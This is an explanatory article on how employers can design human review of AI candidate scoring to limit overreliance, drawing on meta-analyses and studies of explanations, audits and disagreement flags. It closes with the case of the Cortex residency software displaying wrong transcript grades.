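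Whether the person or the AI was better to begin with mattered much more. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments included two tasks with the same design and the same AI accuracy, 73 per cent. People classifying pictures of birds scored 81 per cent without the AI and 90 with it. People spotting fake hotel reviews scored 55 per cent without the AI and 69 with it, less than the AI scored alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement.

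In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same three researchers used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers, all on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35), although only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. This time, the gains over people alone were larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

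That finding is more encouraging than the 2024 result, but it doesn't show that explanations help people catch errors. As in the used-car experiment, people may simply have accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. The experiments with explanations may also have differed from those without them in other ways, such as the task or the participants. The researchers call this part of the analysis exploratory, and they checked only small samples of the agents' work by hand.

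Both reviews cover many kinds of task, so their averages can't predict how well recruiters would do with a particular system. The averages suggest that an employer should first compare its reviewers' accuracy with the software's, using the employer's own rubric. A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall may still be more accurate on one criterion, and could focus on that one. In the newer review, human-AI combinations also did better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, although that result is exploratory too.

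### Changing what reviewers see, and when

Employers can change the wording of the AI's reasons and the order and form in which reviewers see its output. Most of the evidence on such changes comes from fields other than hiring, and much of it from experiments that Fok and Weld or Mishra and colleagues summarise.

Reviewers can score an answer themselves before the software shows its score. Fok and Weld cite several studies in which people who saw an explanation before forming their own view anchored on the AI's answer. Measures that make people think before accepting advice, known as cognitive forcing, have reduced overreliance, but people work more slowly, put in more effort and may like the system less.

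Reviewers who rate candidates before seeing the AI's verdicts can use disagreements to find possible errors. Suppose the AI gets 75 of 100 yes-or-no verdicts right and a reviewer working alone gets 72 right, close to the rates in the experiments by Cecil and colleagues. If their mistakes are unrelated, they would disagree on 39 verdicts, with the AI wrong in 18 and the reviewer wrong in 21. Comparing verdicts would flag 18 of the AI's 25 errors but wouldn't show who is right, so the reviewer would have to recheck all 39, ideally against quotations. The AI's other seven errors would stay hidden because the reviewer made the same mistakes.

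The main drawback is that the reviewer does all the scoring the software was meant to spare them. An employer could limit this scoring to candidates near the cut-off, but would then miss larger errors further down. It could also record the reviewer's rating before they see the AI score, after they see it, and again after they see the reason for it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) uses a similar staged design to separate the effect of a prediction from that of its explanation. It also concludes that different tasks may need different kinds of support, which is a reason to test a workflow on the actual job.

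**Reasons without a score.** The software could instead show what it found in the answer and leave the scoring to the reviewer. Fok and Weld call this approach evaluative AI, which presents evidence about several options without recommending one. It may reduce anchoring, but it takes more mental effort. The wording also has to be neutral, because a phrase like "only a basic plan" reveals the score. For Brandt, the page could list the three steps the rubric requires for a 4 in planning, with a quotation next to each. The software could still mislead the reviewer by overlooking a step, so the full transcript would have to be easy to open.

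**Evidence for and against.** A system can also quote the passages that support a score and those that count against it. This addresses the problem of the film review, where the highlighted praise was real but incomplete. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which inconsistencies within a single explanation made people rely less on wrong answers in particular, which is the effect an employer would want. However, a model told to find evidence against every score may produce weak objections to correct scores, and reviewers may then wrongly override more of them. The reviewer also has more to read. Letting the system report "nothing found" would help, but the reviewer would then have to check another claim about missing evidence.

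**Flagging disagreement.** Software can score an answer several times, or with different models, and mark the scores that vary. The used-car experiment suggests that displaying the disagreement alone may have no effect. Mishra and colleagues also describe a study in which disagreement from a second AI made people rely less on the first, whether or not the first AI was right. They propose showing separate assessments only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict and what it implies about reliability, but they have not tested this.

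An employer can test whether disagreement helps identify errors by comparing flagged and unflagged scores with careful human ratings. Suppose 25 of 100 scores are wrong, and 12 of those are among 20 flagged scores. Then 60 per cent of flagged scores are wrong, compared with about 16 per cent of the rest. That would justify sending flagged scores to a reviewer and explaining that more than half of such scores have been wrong. But 13 errors would remain among the unflagged scores, which reviewers might check less carefully. Extra runs also cost money, and they can't expose a mistake that the software makes every time.

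Reviewers can discuss scores with the software one criterion at a time. If a reviewer gives Brandt a 4 for planning and the software gave her a 2, the discussion can focus on the evidence about planning alone. Mishra and colleagues cite a study in which people gave opinions on separate aspects of a decision and discussed disagreements with the system. They relied on the AI more appropriately than with ordinary explanations. Such discussions take time, and Fok and Weld warn that interactive explanations can reinforce people's biases. A fluent system might also persuade a reviewer to change a correct score, so the page should keep the reviewer's first rating and the transcript visible.

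In a random audit, trained assessors can rescore randomly chosen answers without seeing the AI's scores. If the sample includes rejected candidates, the audit can reveal errors on pages that reviewers never open. If 25 of 100 sampled scores are wrong, the true error rate is probably between about 17 and 33 per cent. If 100 of 400 are wrong, the range narrows to about 21 to 29 per cent. An audit corrects only the scores in the sample, so the employer has to act on any pattern it reveals, for example by rescoring every planning answer.

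### Wrong grades in Cortex

In a recent case from medical recruitment, reviewers caught errors by checking a source record. Cortex, a program made by the US company Thalamus, is designed for hospitals selecting new doctors for residency, their specialist training. It reads grades from medical school transcripts and displays them in a standard form, so reviewers can compare applicants from schools with different grading scales. In autumn 2025, users reported that some of the displayed grades were wrong.

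Thalamus acknowledged a small number of such reports in *Cortex Core Clerkship Grades and Transcript Normalization* (2025). In *A Community Update on Cortex Transcript Normalization* (2025), it counted 10 reported inaccuracies among more than 4,000 customer inquiries and attributed them to errors in reading poor-quality or badly aligned documents. It wrote that in every case faculty found the right grade when they checked the official transcript and the school's written evaluation.

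Kelley Drye's *The Algorithm Ate My Residency (And Other Stories for Employers)*, a law firm's post, relays a WIRED report that physicians at a national meeting saw applicants' grades change on the screen. According to the full post on Mondaq, the company's chief executive attributed this to the display failing to keep up with a user's clicks. People would suspect a grade that changes as they watch even if they had no transcript, so this episode does not show that the physicians found the errors by comparing records. The evidence for that comparison is the company's own account.

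We also can't tell from that account how often reviewers catch wrong grades. Thalamus could count only errors that somebody had noticed and reported, or that its own checks had found. If a programme director trusted a wrong grade, that error would not be among the 10 reports. Futurism cites an editorial in the journal *Laryngoscope* that described "persistent errors" in Cortex that could harm applications, which suggests that some users took the problem more seriously than the company did.

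Thalamus now puts the accuracy of the grades above 99.3 per cent, so up to 7 in every 1,000 could be wrong. At that rate, if each applicant had seven grades and errors were independent, about 1 applicant in 20 would have at least one wrong grade. Errors probably cluster in transcripts that are hard to read, so fewer applicants would be affected, but some would have several wrong grades. The company had checked a sample from each school and withheld grades from transcripts it knew the software read badly, but errors still reached users.

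Cortex made checking unusually easy. The applicant's summary page linked to the official transcript and displayed a reminder to verify the grades, and a grade either matches the transcript or doesn't. Checking a grade is similar to checking the answer to Fok and Weld's question about Einstein's birthplace. A planning score can't be checked against an official record, so a reviewer who opens Brandt's transcript still has to judge how well her words demonstrate planning.

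The grades were also not AI judgements of the applicants. *AI Transforms Otolaryngology* (Ahmed, Krane and colleagues, 2026) describes Cortex as a system that organises information, while human reviewers give the scores. Chad Markey, a medical student, suspected that Cortex had penalised him for leaves of absence. He reconstructed its method from patents held by Thalamus, the company behind it, and tested his suspicion on invented applicants. Thalamus denied that it had scored or ranked anyone that season, and an experiment on a reconstruction can't show what happened to his application.

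Thalamus also promised a portal where applicants and medical schools could see the extracted grades and confirm or dispute them, starting with the season that opened in July 2026.
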